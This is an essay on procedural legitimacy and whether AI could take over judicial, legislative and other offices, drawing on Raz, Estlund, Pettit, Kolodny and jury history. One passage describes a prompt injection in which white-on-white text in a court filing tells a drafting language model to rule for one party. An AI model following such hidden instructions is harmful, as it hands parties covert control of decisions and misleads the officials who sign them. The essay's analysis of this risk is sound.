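# Decisions whose authority comes from who decides: juries, elections, lot, ordination, heredity, and delegation to AI

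## What it means for authority to come from who decides

Many decisions in law, politics and religion bind people because the right person or body made them. A jury's verdict settles a criminal charge, an election fills a seat in parliament, the church recognizes a priest's absolution, and in a constitutional monarchy a bill becomes law when the monarch assents to it. These decisions bind even if someone else would have judged the matter better. Many other decisions get their authority from the decider's skill, and can lose it when someone more skilled disagrees.

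If a hospital replaces a surgeon with a better one, the patient loses nothing that matters to him. If the surgeon's licence turns out to have lapsed, she is in trouble with the regulator, but the patient's appendix has still been removed. But if twelve people wiser than any ordinary jury followed a whole trial from the public gallery, without being selected or sworn in, they might well reach the right answer. Their answer would still not be a verdict, and no one would be allowed to imprison anyone because of it.

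A surgeon has competence-based legitimacy, which means her decisions carry authority because she gets better results than the alternatives. A jury has procedural legitimacy because the authority of its decisions comes from who made them and by what procedure, whether or not they are good decisions. Validity is whether an official or sacramental act takes effect, as distinct from whether the person did it well.

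Courts have ruled on real cases similar to the imagined one. In 2007 the Georgia Supreme Court, in *Spencer v. The State*, considered a jury that had acquitted Spencer of malice murder and convicted him on other charges, including felony murder, after the trial court forgot to administer the jurors' oath. Everyone agreed that the convictions were void, but Spencer argued that the acquittal should stand. Without considering whether the jurors had been right about the murder, the judges held that the state could try him for malice murder again, because an unsworn jury was "wholly without authority to pass upon any of the issues".

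Other American courts are divided. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed a conviction by an unsworn jury in 2022 (Illinois State Bar Association, summary of *People v. Moon*), while Colorado's court of appeals held in 2024 that a missing oath does not automatically require reversal (*Colorado Lawyer*, on *People v. Torrez*). In Michigan, a conviction stood even though a clerk had read jurors the wrong oath. The state's Supreme Court described the oath in that case as "a conscious promise to adopt a particular mindset" (quoted in the Michigan Courts' guide *Oaths or Affirmations*). Judge Murray (2025), dissenting in *People of the State of Michigan v Jamual Bohannon*, applied the same reasoning to a jury that the trial judge had wrongly reminded of an oath to return a true verdict. But in April 2026 the same three judges denied the defendant relief (State Bar of Michigan, summary of *People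 v. Bohannon*, 2026).

The courts disagree about what an oath is for. In Georgia it turns twelve people into a jury, so nothing else can replace it. In Michigan it is a means of making jurors fair, so a verdict can stand without it if the judge's other instructions served that purpose. Even the lenient courts, though, were ruling on people whom a court had summoned, selected and seated, rather than spectators who had volunteered. The same disagreement about the oath's purpose arises for every office that a machine might fill.

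### Accepting an authority and owing it obedience

"Legitimacy" can mean that people accept an authority (the descriptive sense) or that they ought to accept it (the normative sense). *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) frames these as the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. A government can have what philosophers call effective or de facto authority, meaning that people obey it, without having any right to rule, and people can also reject an authority they ought to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also distinguishes normative legitimacy from justice. On John Rawls's view, for example, an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Procedural legitimacy depends on this distinction, because without it an unjust law would bind nobody, even if it were properly passed.

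The descriptive tradition goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, who sorted authority by the kind of belief that supports it:

- Traditional authority rests on a belief in the sanctity of very old customs and in the status of those who rule under them. Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, called it the authority of the "eternal yesterday".
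- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to the exceptional holiness, heroism or character of one person.
- Legal authority, which he also called rational, rests on a belief in the legality of rules and in the right of people whom those rules put in office to give commands. Obedience goes to the office, and only within its scope.

Weber did not expect to find any of these types of authority in pure form. For him, a person obeys when they act because of the command itself, whatever they think of its content. This is very close to procedural legitimacy from the point of view of the person who obeys.

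Weber's list does not include skill, and he says explicitly that influence based on some kind of superiority, such as skill in sport or discussion, is not by itself authority. The legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the rational type as government that solves real social problems, but Weber ties it to legality and does not mention problem-solving. For Weber, authority depends on results mainly in the charismatic type. A charismatic leader who fails his followers for long enough is likely to lose his authority. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, whom a flood or drought could force into public penance or even abdication.

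Political scientists who study democracy give more weight to results. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Fritz Scharpf (1998) started from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. He called the first input legitimacy, where decisions bind because they express what the governed want, and the second output legitimacy, where decisions bind because they serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone. He meant both as reasons why people have a moral duty to obey decisions they dislike. He thought input legitimacy was weaker alone than it looks, because a majority vote gives the outvoted minority a reason to comply only if the majority takes the minority's welfare into account.

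Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* places throughput legitimacy between input and output legitimacy. Throughput legitimacy is how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the processes inside government are. She found that good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results, but good process hardly makes up for a lack of either, while corrupt or biased process discredits both. Output legitimacy is the same as competence-based legitimacy, and input legitimacy is procedural. Throughput legitimacy is mostly procedural too, but it includes effectiveness, which depends partly on competence.

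It is hard to tell from behaviour whether people care about having a say or about the outcome. Engel describes an experiment he ran with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed a 30 per cent tax, which went to charitable or other organisations on a list of ten. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay to have a vote on it. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. They may have wanted a say for its own sake, but most also believed, correctly, that other voters would pick recipients they found acceptable, and the experimenters concluded that people were buying a say in order to get the outcome. I would not rely heavily on this as a guide to delegating decisions to AI, because the alternative to voting was a lottery, not a decider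 who chose well.

### Procedures with and without a right answer

There can be a better decider only if there is a right answer to find. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three cases in *A Theory of Justice* (1999).

Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, when several people want to divide a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. He will cut equal slices because any other division would leave him with the smallest.

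In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome, but the procedure isn't guaranteed to reach it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. The rules of evidence are designed to achieve this, but a trial can still convict an innocent man even when everyone behaves properly.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. Suppose people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating. A fair bet has an expected gain of zero, such as staking £1 on a coin toss at even odds, since ½ × £1 − ½ × £1 = 0. The bets could divide the players' money in any way, including leaving one player with all of it, and whatever division results is fair. Rawls added that the players must actually have made the bets, so nobody can justify taking the others' money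 by pointing out that a run of coin tosses might have ended that way.

### The replacement test

This suggests a test for any office. If a machine decided better than the office-holder in every case, what, if anything, would its decisions still lack? The test assumes the machine decides better, so it rules out objections about errors, bias or hacking, and any objection that remains is about who decides.

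The answer differs among Rawls's cases. If a machine cuts the cake equally, everyone still gets a fair share. The supposition breaks down for the bets, because there is nothing for the machine to be better at. It could at most predict the result, and even a perfect forecast of an election would not elect anyone. The trial is a harder case. It has an outside standard, the truth about the crime, so a more accurate machine seems like a clear improvement. Yet the Georgia judges threw out both the convictions and the acquittal without asking whether the verdicts were true.

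A legislature may also be able to supply what the machine lacks. Twelve unsworn jurors need only an oath, and perhaps a machine needs only a statute that names it as a court. Or the machine may lack something that no statute can confer. It would lack very little under Joseph Raz's theory of authority, but a good deal under David Estlund's.

Most real offices mix the two kinds of authority. A pilot's authority is close to the surgeon's. If an automatic system landed every flight more safely than any crew, passengers would be better off, but the captain also has legal command on board, and someone would still have to hold it. A judge's authority is less like the surgeon's. Litigants want the law applied correctly, which is why states require judges to have legal training, but a wrong judgment binds until a higher court sets it aside, even if a law professor, who has no power to bind anyone,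 has reached a better one. Under German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, judges and other officials who exercise sovereign power must owe their appointment to a government that Parliament put in office, and so in the end to the voters. Private bodies may exercise such powers only with an explicit justification. Superior expertise can be one, and the test assumes that the machine has it.

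Most offices whose authority comes from who decides require some minimum competence, but skill beyond that minimum does not bring more authority. Jurors must be impartial and able to follow the case, but the cleverest juror still has only one vote. A member of parliament usually needs only to meet rules on matters such as age and citizenship and then win an election, and a machine with better policies would not have won one. It is also unclear what "better" means when members are settling conflicts between groups that want different things. Churches train their priests, but in Catholic teaching a layman who recites the words of consecration over bread consecrates nothing, however learned and devout he is, and the same would be true of a machine. Monarchs qualify by birth, though monarchies provide regents for those who are children or incapacitated.

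### Replacing, advising and ratifying

In the test, a machine takes the human's place. Machines can also contribute to decisions in other ways, and arguments about AI often fail to distinguish these roles. Suppose a judge has to sentence a burglar. If the law makes the machine's output the sentence, with no human act needed, the machine has replaced her. If she reads the file, consults the machine's recommendation and then makes up her own mind, the machine has advised her. This is a hybrid decision, in which a human consults an AI recommendation and keeps the final say. If the machine drafts the whole judgment and she approves it, she has ratified a decision the machine prepared.

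Only replacement takes away the judge's formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Under both advice and ratification she still signs the decision, but who has real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, can differ greatly. Nominal review is the extreme form of ratification, where she gives the draft too little scrutiny to change the outcome. Engel mentions a trick that shows how a judge can keep formal authority without real authority. A litigant adds an instruction to rule in his favour to a court filing, in white type on a white background. The language model reads the instruction, but the judge does not see it. If she signs the resulting draft, she has issued a judgment in proper form whose content came from one of the parties.

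A draft can also carry moral commitments that nobody in the institution chose. In a 2025 study, Engel and two colleagues gave four language models dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four intervened more often than human participants when the sacrifice meant pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or giving up one patient for five others, Claude was reluctant to intervene, while the other three did so readily. Instructions to reason from a different moral theory changed Gemini's answers, changed Mistral's somewhat and hardly affected Llama's. Newer models will give different numbers, but an official who works from a prepared text still starts from a person's or a model's view of what matters.

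How often the official overrules the machine does not settle who is deciding. A judge who approves 99 drafts in 100 may be signing without reading, or she may be reading closely and finding little to correct, and her valid signature looks the same either way. Telling the two apart requires knowing what she does with a bad draft, which could be tested by slipping some in.

An office can therefore keep issuing verdicts, statutes and assents in proper form while someone or something else makes the decisions. Some writers on AI fear that many such changes will add up to what they call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. Procedural legitimacy gives a society a reason to keep a person in the office, but it is unclear whether it also protects that person's role in making the decisions.

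## Arguments that it matters who decides, tested against a better machine

Philosophers who argue about who should rule have usually compared ordinary citizens with wiser people. When the wiser party is a machine instead, some good objections to rule by the wise lose their force and others get stronger.

### The case for the better decider

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked out the most influential theory of when one party's orders bind another. The difficulty, as Raz put it in *The Problem of Authority*, is to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority earns the right to give orders by serving the people under it. Its order gives them a reason to act, and also a reason to set aside most of their own reasons for acting otherwise. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in Raz's work:

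1. A person would act better on the reasons she already has if she followed the authority's orders than if she did not. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
2. On the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself. This is the independence condition.
3. The authority's orders come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her. This is the dependence thesis.

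Suppose an AI system calculates insulin doses more reliably than a woman with diabetes can. She already has a reason to take the right dose, because she wants to keep her blood sugar steady, and she will take it more often if she follows the system than if she adjusts its figures. That is enough to satisfy the first condition, which does not require the authority to be a person. The same reasoning would extend to tax or environmental law if a machine could work out better than a legislature what people already have reason to do.

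The independence condition excludes decisions that people need to make for themselves even if they make them badly. Raz thought that people partly create their own values by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. Even if a machine could pick a better husband for a woman than she could, it would have no right to order her to marry him. It is much less clear that the condition excludes machine rule in politics, because one voter among millions decides almost nothing for herself.

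Under the dependence thesis, it matters how the machine works. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would let an AI replace judges if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. As Tasioulas explains in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Volokh does not require the system to follow legal rules internally, as long as its decisions conform to them. Such a machine could meet Raz's first condition by giving the right orders but fail his third by not weighing anyone's reasons. A follower of Raz would have to drop the third condition for machines or ask for evidence about how they reach their decisions.

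Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby points out that this fits badly with other parts of Raz's work, in which a government that is right about how people should live can bind citizens who are wrong about it. The requirement matters a great deal for a machine that reasons better than the people under it. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert has authority over people only if they can choose to obey the expert without running into the same problems that made them need one. Someone who cannot tell good economic policy from bad may be no better at telling good economic advisers from bad ones. A track record can solve this where results are quick and clear, as with insulin doses, but the results of a pension reform take decades to arrive, and people disagree about which were good.

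The American philosopher Richard Arneson applies a similar standard to whole systems of government. He is an instrumentalist, meaning that he judges political power only by what it produces:

1. A system of government is justified if it produces morally better results over time than any feasible alternative.
2. Democracy has produced better results than the alternatives that people have tried.
3. So democracy is justified for as long as no feasible alternative does better.

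In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He argues that if engineers could rule out bias, hacking and manipulation, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand political decisions over to the algocrat. An instrumentalist could still count the risk of an irreversible mistake among the results, which would be a reason to keep some way of taking the power back.

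Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, as a matter of right. His argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens have a right that competent people exercise any political power over them, and do so competently.
2. Universal suffrage gives some of that power to incompetent voters, so it violates the right.
3. In most cases, therefore, societies should restrict the vote to citizens who are competent enough.

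Although the first premise mentions competent people, the right is presumably meant to protect citizens from bad decisions, and a reliable machine would do that too. Brennan sets a minimum standard of competence, so citizens who meet it could keep their votes even if a machine were far more competent. If he required the most competent decision-maker available, no human would keep a vote.

Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, denies that Raz's normal justification thesis captures when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes cannot completely explain a democracy's authority. If they are right, good results would not be enough to give a machine authority either, but someone still has to explain what the machine would lack.

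### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, thinks that it would lack a justification that everyone under it could accept. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians sets out the argument he attacks in three steps:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others, or find them more reliably.
3. When some citizens know better, this justifies giving them political authority over those who know less.

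Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more than her patient, but as Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis.

His replacement is a requirement of general acceptability. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund holds that a government must be able to justify its authority to the people under it in terms beyond "qualified" objection. A qualified objection can be mistaken, but not crazy or vicious. Someone who complains that an arrangement does not make him king has no qualified objection. Estlund doesn't give a general rule for telling which objections qualify, although much of the argument depends on which ones do.

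Estlund tests the requirement on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that a well-educated population will, other things being equal, rule more wisely. But university graduates are disproportionately rich or white, and their biases might cancel the benefits of their education. Suppose the state corrects for this by giving extra votes only to a group of graduates that matches the population in race, class and gender. A doubter could still suspect that the group contains more racists than the population does, which nobody can easily check, or that some trait nobody has thought of goes with education and makes people rule worse. Estlund thinks such suspicions aren't unreasonable given the history of privileged groups, so the extra votes don't meet the requirement even if the doubter is wrong. He made the same point against the economist Bryan Caplan in *The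 Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), arguing that it doesn't matter whether he himself doubts the wisdom of economists, because reasonable citizens could.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, calls the objections about bias and class "technocrats are people, too" arguments, and notes that several objections to technocracy apply more easily to humans than to computers. A machine has no class or family to favour. But Estlund's doubter can object without naming a bias. He can suspect that training has left the machine with a fault that no test has found, and this is at least as reasonable as the same suspicion about graduates. His objection holds even if the machine is better in every case, because it depends on whether people can reasonably doubt that the machine is better.

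If a machine's superiority became as hard to deny as the value of education, Estlund's requirement would no longer exclude it. This could happen fairly soon for forecasting the effects of a tax, but it might never happen for deciding how much a society should sacrifice for its grandchildren, because a record of past results can't settle that question for people with different values.

Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan claims that incompetent people are not entitled to rule over others, not that experts are entitled to rule because they are experts. He accepts that epistocracy seems to fail the acceptability requirement, but considers it less unjust than universal suffrage. His reply supports rule by a machine less than it supports rule by educated voters, because taking votes away from incompetent citizens leaves the competent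 ones in charge, not a machine, unless no citizen is competent enough.

### Objections to standing below another person

Egalitarian philosophers object to relationships in which a ruler stands above the ruled, even if the ruler decides well.

Thomas Christiano bases the duty to obey on respect between citizens. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, presents his argument in this way:

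1. Citizens owe one another public equal respect.
2. Showing it requires them to treat as binding the democratic decisions in which everyone had an equal say.
3. So they have a duty to obey those decisions, even ones they think are mistaken.

Viehoff thinks that this establishes the value of democratic institutions but not a duty to obey them. Christiano still has an advantage over other egalitarians in arguing against rule by a machine, because his argument needs citizens to have an actual say. A machine would weigh everyone's judgement equally only by giving it no weight at all, and it is hard to see how that expresses respect for anyone's judgement.

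Viehoff's own argument doesn't need a positive say:

1. Relationships between equals are valuable in themselves, and the people in them must not act on certain considerations, such as their unequal power.
2. By obeying a procedure that gives nobody more say than anyone else, people avoid acting on those considerations.
3. So the outcomes of such a procedure can bind them.

Two friends who cannot agree on a restaurant can toss a coin, and neither gives way to the other. Viehoff accepts that his argument may extend to coin tosses and lots. If it does, it is hard to exclude a machine that no citizen controls. He holds that justice and mutual concern limit the authority of equal procedures, but a machine that decides well would meet the demands of justice more reliably than a coin.

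Niko Kolodny goes further in making equality a matter between persons. Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, traces much of political thought to a claim against inferiority:

1. Everyone has a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy.
2. People who have less influence than others over political decisions risk standing below them.
3. Democracy gives people equal influence, and so helps to satisfy their claim.

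In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that democracy is justified because it gives people what they want or makes them self-governing. If it is justified instead because it keeps people from being inferior to other people, the argument has no obvious application to a machine. Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can stand above or below one another. He thinks ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake, and ranking her below a piece of software looks like the same mistake.

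The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to domination, which is easier to apply to a machine. His view, in the tradition of Roman republicanism, comes to this:

1. A person is free only if she has enough security, equal to that of other citizens, against anyone's power to interfere at will in her basic liberties.
2. A ruler whose power nobody checks can interfere at will, even if he never does.
3. So nobody is free under an unchecked ruler, however kind he is.

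Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets him say what he likes, so the worker speaks only with permission. By Pettit's test, citizens have enough security if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

Pettit allows that a collective agent, not only a single human being, can dominate someone. But he requires the dominating party to be an agent that knows it can interfere. A speed camera does not meet this requirement. An AI system might, if it had goals of its own and knew that it could choose whether to cut off a citizen's income. Its good record would then be no defence against the charge of domination, just as kindness is no defence for a slave-owner.

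### Whether automation makes people freer and more equal

If domination and hierarchy are relations between agents or persons, then removing persons from government should reduce them. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue for this in detail. In outline:

1. Freedom requires the absence of domination, and social equality requires the absence of hierarchy between people.
2. Officials who apply the law at their own discretion have power over other citizens, even in a democracy.
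3. An automated system has no will of its own and is nobody's social superior.
4. So replacing official discretion with automation makes people freer and more equal.

Republicans usually resist the second premise. Pettit thinks discretion is harmless if citizens have equal influence over the law, the law rests on reasons that all can accept, people can contest decisions and punish abuse, and they have grounds to trust the officials. Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Citizens may have approved this standard and may be able to appeal, but the standard is vague, and courts will often defer to the officer. Whether he searches a particular man still depends on what he decides, and they suspect that anyone who has been through such a search will agree.

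On equality, they borrow Kolodny's idea that laws inherited from the "dead hand of the past" have an advantage. Dead legislators cannot be anyone's superiors, because the living have no continuing social relations with them. But the dead can't apply their laws to new cases, so living officials have to. A machine could take over that work without becoming anyone's superior either.

One objection is that the machine passes on the will of whoever built or bought it. Sparks and Jayaram reply first that even a self-interested ruler has less power if he must fix his criteria in advance than if he decides case by case, because his subjects know how they will be judged and need not flatter him. They are better off but still not free. The second reply is that citizens escape domination only if they control the system as they control the law, through elected representatives, acceptable criteria and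 a right to contest decisions. A bank's lending algorithm meets none of these conditions and simply encodes the bankers' interests. A public system could meet them all, even if appeals went to another machine.

Another objection is that people may be dominated even when no particular person dominates them. Dorothea Gädeke imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but the authorities would punish him effectively only for attacking men. In her view, the women are dominated because of this difference in standing. A machine could apply sexist or caste laws with perfect consistency without improving anyone's status. Sparks and Jayaram respond by turning to social equality, arguing that a well-designed system would apply general rules more faithfully than officials do. That would plausibly help where officials bend fair rules, but not where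 the rules themselves are unfair.

In *Replies*, Kolodny considers complaints about large material and symbolic structures that rank people. One remedy he describes is to give people equal influence over the structures. The other is to change the structures so that they no longer give some people more power or unearned regard than others. A good machine could provide the second remedy without the first.

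### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram do not stop with this result. They expect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. Most theories of relational freedom and equality cannot explain this unease, because they concentrate on removing bad relationships. Perhaps a free and equal society also needs good ones. They consider role-reversibility, the condition that a decider could in turn be subject to the same kind of decision, but few officials other than jurors meet it in full. They prefer an explanation based on blame:

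1. An official judges a citizen, and equality between them may require that the citizen can judge the official in return, by blaming or resenting her.
2. Blame is a response to someone's ill will or lack of concern, and it works partly because the person blamed can feel it.
3. An automated system has no will to blame and feels nothing, so citizens cannot have this relationship with it.

In a caste system, they point out, it is out of place for the lower castes to blame the upper ones. They also imagine a marriage in which the partners have equal influence and decide everything for reasons both accept, but neither is open to the other's resentment. Such a marriage seems to lack something essential. They are less sure about politics. Citizens can criticise a machine and complain about it, and since society isn't a marriage, that may be enough.

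Their argument also counts against much of human government. A clerk who has to follow a rule without discretion is no more to blame for the result than a machine would be, as they acknowledge. It may be possible to blame someone further back, such as the system's designer, but the further she is from the decision, the more easily she can say that she did not foresee it. An official who signs whatever the machine produces is easier to find and can take the blame, but a citizen who resents her for a harsh sentence is resenting someone who did not choose it.

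Sparks and Jayaram add in a footnote that blame might be appropriate for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but they considered this a remote possibility. It is less remote now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks, though people disagree about whether such agents have wills. The footnote creates a difficulty for both halves of their paper, because a machine needs a will both to be sensibly blamed and to dominate anyone. If a machine had a will, blame would begin to make sense, but so would Pettit's complaint about domination. Kolodny's complaint would still not apply, because the machine would not be a human being.

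### Obsolete democracy and the need for authorisation

Lechterman argues that democracy could become obsolete on two of the leading theories, instrumentalism and egalitarianism. If a machine governed much better than people, instrumentalists would have to prefer it. Egalitarians might have no objection, because the machine would not live among citizens as a dictator does, enjoying privileges and expecting deference. Lechterman thinks that democracy's defenders need better arguments, not that people should give it up. He suggests that people might feel alienated from a world they had no part in making, but admits that many would accept some alienation in return for a large reduction in injustice.

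Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, tries to supply a better argument. He imagines an AI that draws up policies from data about the whole population, and names it Landru after a computer in *Star Trek*. People generally agree that its policies are far better than politicians' policies. At first politicians adopt its proposals. Then one departs from its advice, with bad consequences, and the angry citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru decide everything.

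Slater compares the citizens to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer would have ordered the same furniture, but he can still feel wronged. From this he builds an argument about autonomy:

1. A group governs itself only if it is responsible for the decisions that shape its life.
2. It is responsible for a decision only if it authorised that decision and understood something about it.
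3. So a public that leaves all its policies to a machine does not govern itself, even if the machine always chooses what the public would have chosen.

A better machine would not answer this argument, because Slater already assumes perfect performance. He also argues that the referendum authorising Landru to decide can't secure the citizens' autonomy, because autonomy belongs to a life or a history as a whole, not to a single vote. Estlund (2019) mentions the underlying puzzle of whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it. On Slater's account, the public would need a regular say and enough explanation to understand why the machine chose one policy over another. Some citizens could study the explanations and pass them on to the rest. He imagines a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, but does not say exactly how often would be enough.

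The demand for explanation is very old. Tasioulas opens his chapter with Plato's contrast between two kinds of doctor. The slaves' doctor prescribes without explaining anything, while the doctor of free people explains the illness and does not treat patients until they consent. Slater asks for something like the second doctor's approach in politics.

The argument is weakest when it moves from one person to a whole people. A patient can refuse an operation, but a citizen who votes against Landru still lives under it if the majority votes for it. It isn't obvious in what sense she has then authorised its decisions or governs herself. This is one reason to take seriously Kolodny's denial that self-government justifies democracy. But even someone who shares his doubts can see a difference between a public that regularly reviews its policies and one that has stopped asking about them.

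### Who sets the machine's aims

Many proposals for government by AI leave the aims to people. Sætra, who defends one of them, argues that a society should first settle its fundamental values and judge policies by them. It should then adopt the best policies, and let AI find them if AI is better at doing so. He concludes that the usual political objections do not defeat this arrangement, provided that humans control society's direction and fundamental goals and have mechanisms for control and backup.

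If a minister or a company alone chooses the machine's aims, people are again ruling other people, through the machine. Kolodny's objection then applies again, because some citizens have more influence than others over how everyone lives. So does Pettit's, because whoever can change the aims at will can interfere with everybody at will. Sparks and Jayaram's argument therefore depends on their requirement that citizens control the system equally. *Democracy and Social Equality* describes a familiar version of this idea, in which democratic accountability turns officials into agents of the citizens who would otherwise be their subjects. A machine that citizens control equally could be their agent in the same way.

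Aims are harder to separate from means than the proposal suggests, and Sætra himself accepts that technical questions are also political. Suppose voters tell a machine to reduce road deaths without making travel much slower. Someone then has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one life. Voters can leave that to the machine, but then they have chosen little more than a vague aim. If they decide it themselves, they have to settle the same kind of question for hospitals, schools and prisons, and they soon end up making most of the decisions.

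A machine might infer the aims from what people already want. Lechterman discusses proposals to replace votes with data from people's purchases, travel and online activity. He objects that this data may reveal people's vices better than their values, and that people form their political views partly by arguing with one another. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue more basically that a public has no single will independent of the procedures for finding it, so every method of measuring it builds in choices about what to count. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people understand one another, but not to make binding decisions.

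The remaining possibility is an algocrat that sets its own aims. Nobody would rule through it, provided its developers had not chosen its values during training. But a machine that forms its own aims and imposes them on people comes very close to being a dominating agent in Pettit's sense.

### What people would have to keep

The arguments differ in how much of government they would leave to people if a better machine were available.

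| Argument | The least that people would have to keep |
|---|---|
| Arneson: best results | The power to revoke, as insurance against error |
| Raz: service to the subject | Personal choices, and the means to check that the machine is reliable |
| Brennan: competent rule | Nothing in particular, if a machine counts as competent |
| Estlund: acceptability to all qualified views | Every decision on which people can reasonably doubt the machine |
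| Christiano: public equal respect | An equal say in making the laws |
| Viehoff and Kolodny: no person above another | Equal influence over the aims, if anyone has influence over them |
| Pettit: non-domination | Shared control of the aims, and the power to contest decisions and revoke the machine's authority |
| Slater: authorisation | The choice of aims, and regular, informed votes on important policies |
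| Sparks and Jayaram: someone to blame | Every decision that applies the law to a particular person at an official's discretion |

Only the argument from blame directly supports keeping a human decider in individual cases, and its proponents are unsure of it. Estlund's objection could apply to just as many decisions at first, but to fewer as the evidence for a machine improved. Under most of the other arguments, a machine could make a great many decisions as long as citizens controlled its purpose.

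The power to revoke is the easiest to keep on paper. To use it, people must be able to tell when the machine has gone wrong and to manage without it. A parliament may have formal authority to switch off the system that runs its tax service, but it has very little real authority over taxation if no one on the staff can still assess a tax return.

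## Deciders chosen by lot: juries and citizens' assemblies

A criminal jury consists of people without legal training who hold power over someone else's liberty for a few days. Courts choose them largely by sortition, the selection of office-holders or deciders by lot. A random draw isn't expected to pick the ablest citizens, so juries are a good case for studying authority that doesn't depend on skill. But some defenders of juries think that twelve ordinary people decide well together, and researchers have tested that claim.

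### How twelve people become a jury

In England, officials use a computer to pick names at random from the electoral register and summon those people for jury service. They have to come unless the law disqualifies them or the officials excuse them, and nobody can volunteer. The state, which brings the prosecution, therefore cannot choose who decides the case. Defendants would want that protection even if the state chose clever jurors.

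At court, a clerk draws twelve names by ballot from a larger group. In the United States, lawyers then question the candidates. They can reject any number for a good reason and, in most states, a few without giving a reason. This makes the jury less random, but it lets the defendant object to the people who will judge him.

The jurors then take an oath to give a true verdict according to the evidence. They hold an office once they have sworn it, and the Georgia case of the unsworn jury shows how important the oath can be.

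Jurors deliberate in secret. An English juror who reveals what the others said commits a crime. American federal courts usually refuse to hear jurors' evidence about their own deliberations, and in *Tanner v. United States* (1987) the Supreme Court refused even though jurors had reported that others drank and took drugs during the trial. Secrecy lets jurors speak freely and protects them from revenge. It also makes it harder to challenge a verdict by showing that the jurors reached it badly.

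A jury's verdict is one or two words, without reasons. A court of appeal can examine the judge's instructions and the evidence, but not the jury's reasoning. Jurors who disagree about why a man is guilty can still convict him, and he may never learn what persuaded them.

A jury's acquittal is almost final. American prosecutors cannot appeal against one, even if it makes no sense. In *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024), a jury had found a man insane on one murder charge and sane on another, although both concerned the same killing. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that Georgia could not try him again on the charge that ended in acquittal. Since 2005, English law has allowed retrials after an acquittal, but only for serious crimes and on new and compelling evidence. Because defendants can appeal against convictions much more easily, a jury's decision is final mainly when it acquits.

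### From the ordeal to Bushel's case

English courts once left hard criminal cases to God through trial by ordeal. In one kind of ordeal, the accused carried a hot iron, and a priest inspected the hand three days later to see whether it was healing cleanly. In another, officials lowered him into water that a priest had blessed, and he was innocent if he sank. The priest's role made the result a divine judgment, so the ordeal lost its authority in 1215, when the Fourth Lateran Council, a general council of the Catholic Church, forbade clergy to take part.

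The English government had no replacement ready. In 1219 the council ruling for the young Henry III told the travelling judges to imprison people suspected of the worst crimes, to make others leave the country and to use their discretion about the rest. Groups of local men already had to name suspects, and the judges began asking such men whether a suspect was guilty. These early jurors were neighbours who might know what had happened, so they had some claim to competence.

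No law made a suspect in medieval England accept a jury's verdict, which weakened the jury's claim to authority. He had to agree to jury trial, or "put himself upon the country". Courts treated this consent as necessary to a jury's authority, and for centuries they tortured people to get it. A statute of 1275 sent notorious suspects who refused to a harsh prison, and this developed into pressing them under heavy weights. Some chose to die that way because the Crown took the property of convicted felons, and they would die unconvicted. Parliament did not end the practice until 1772.

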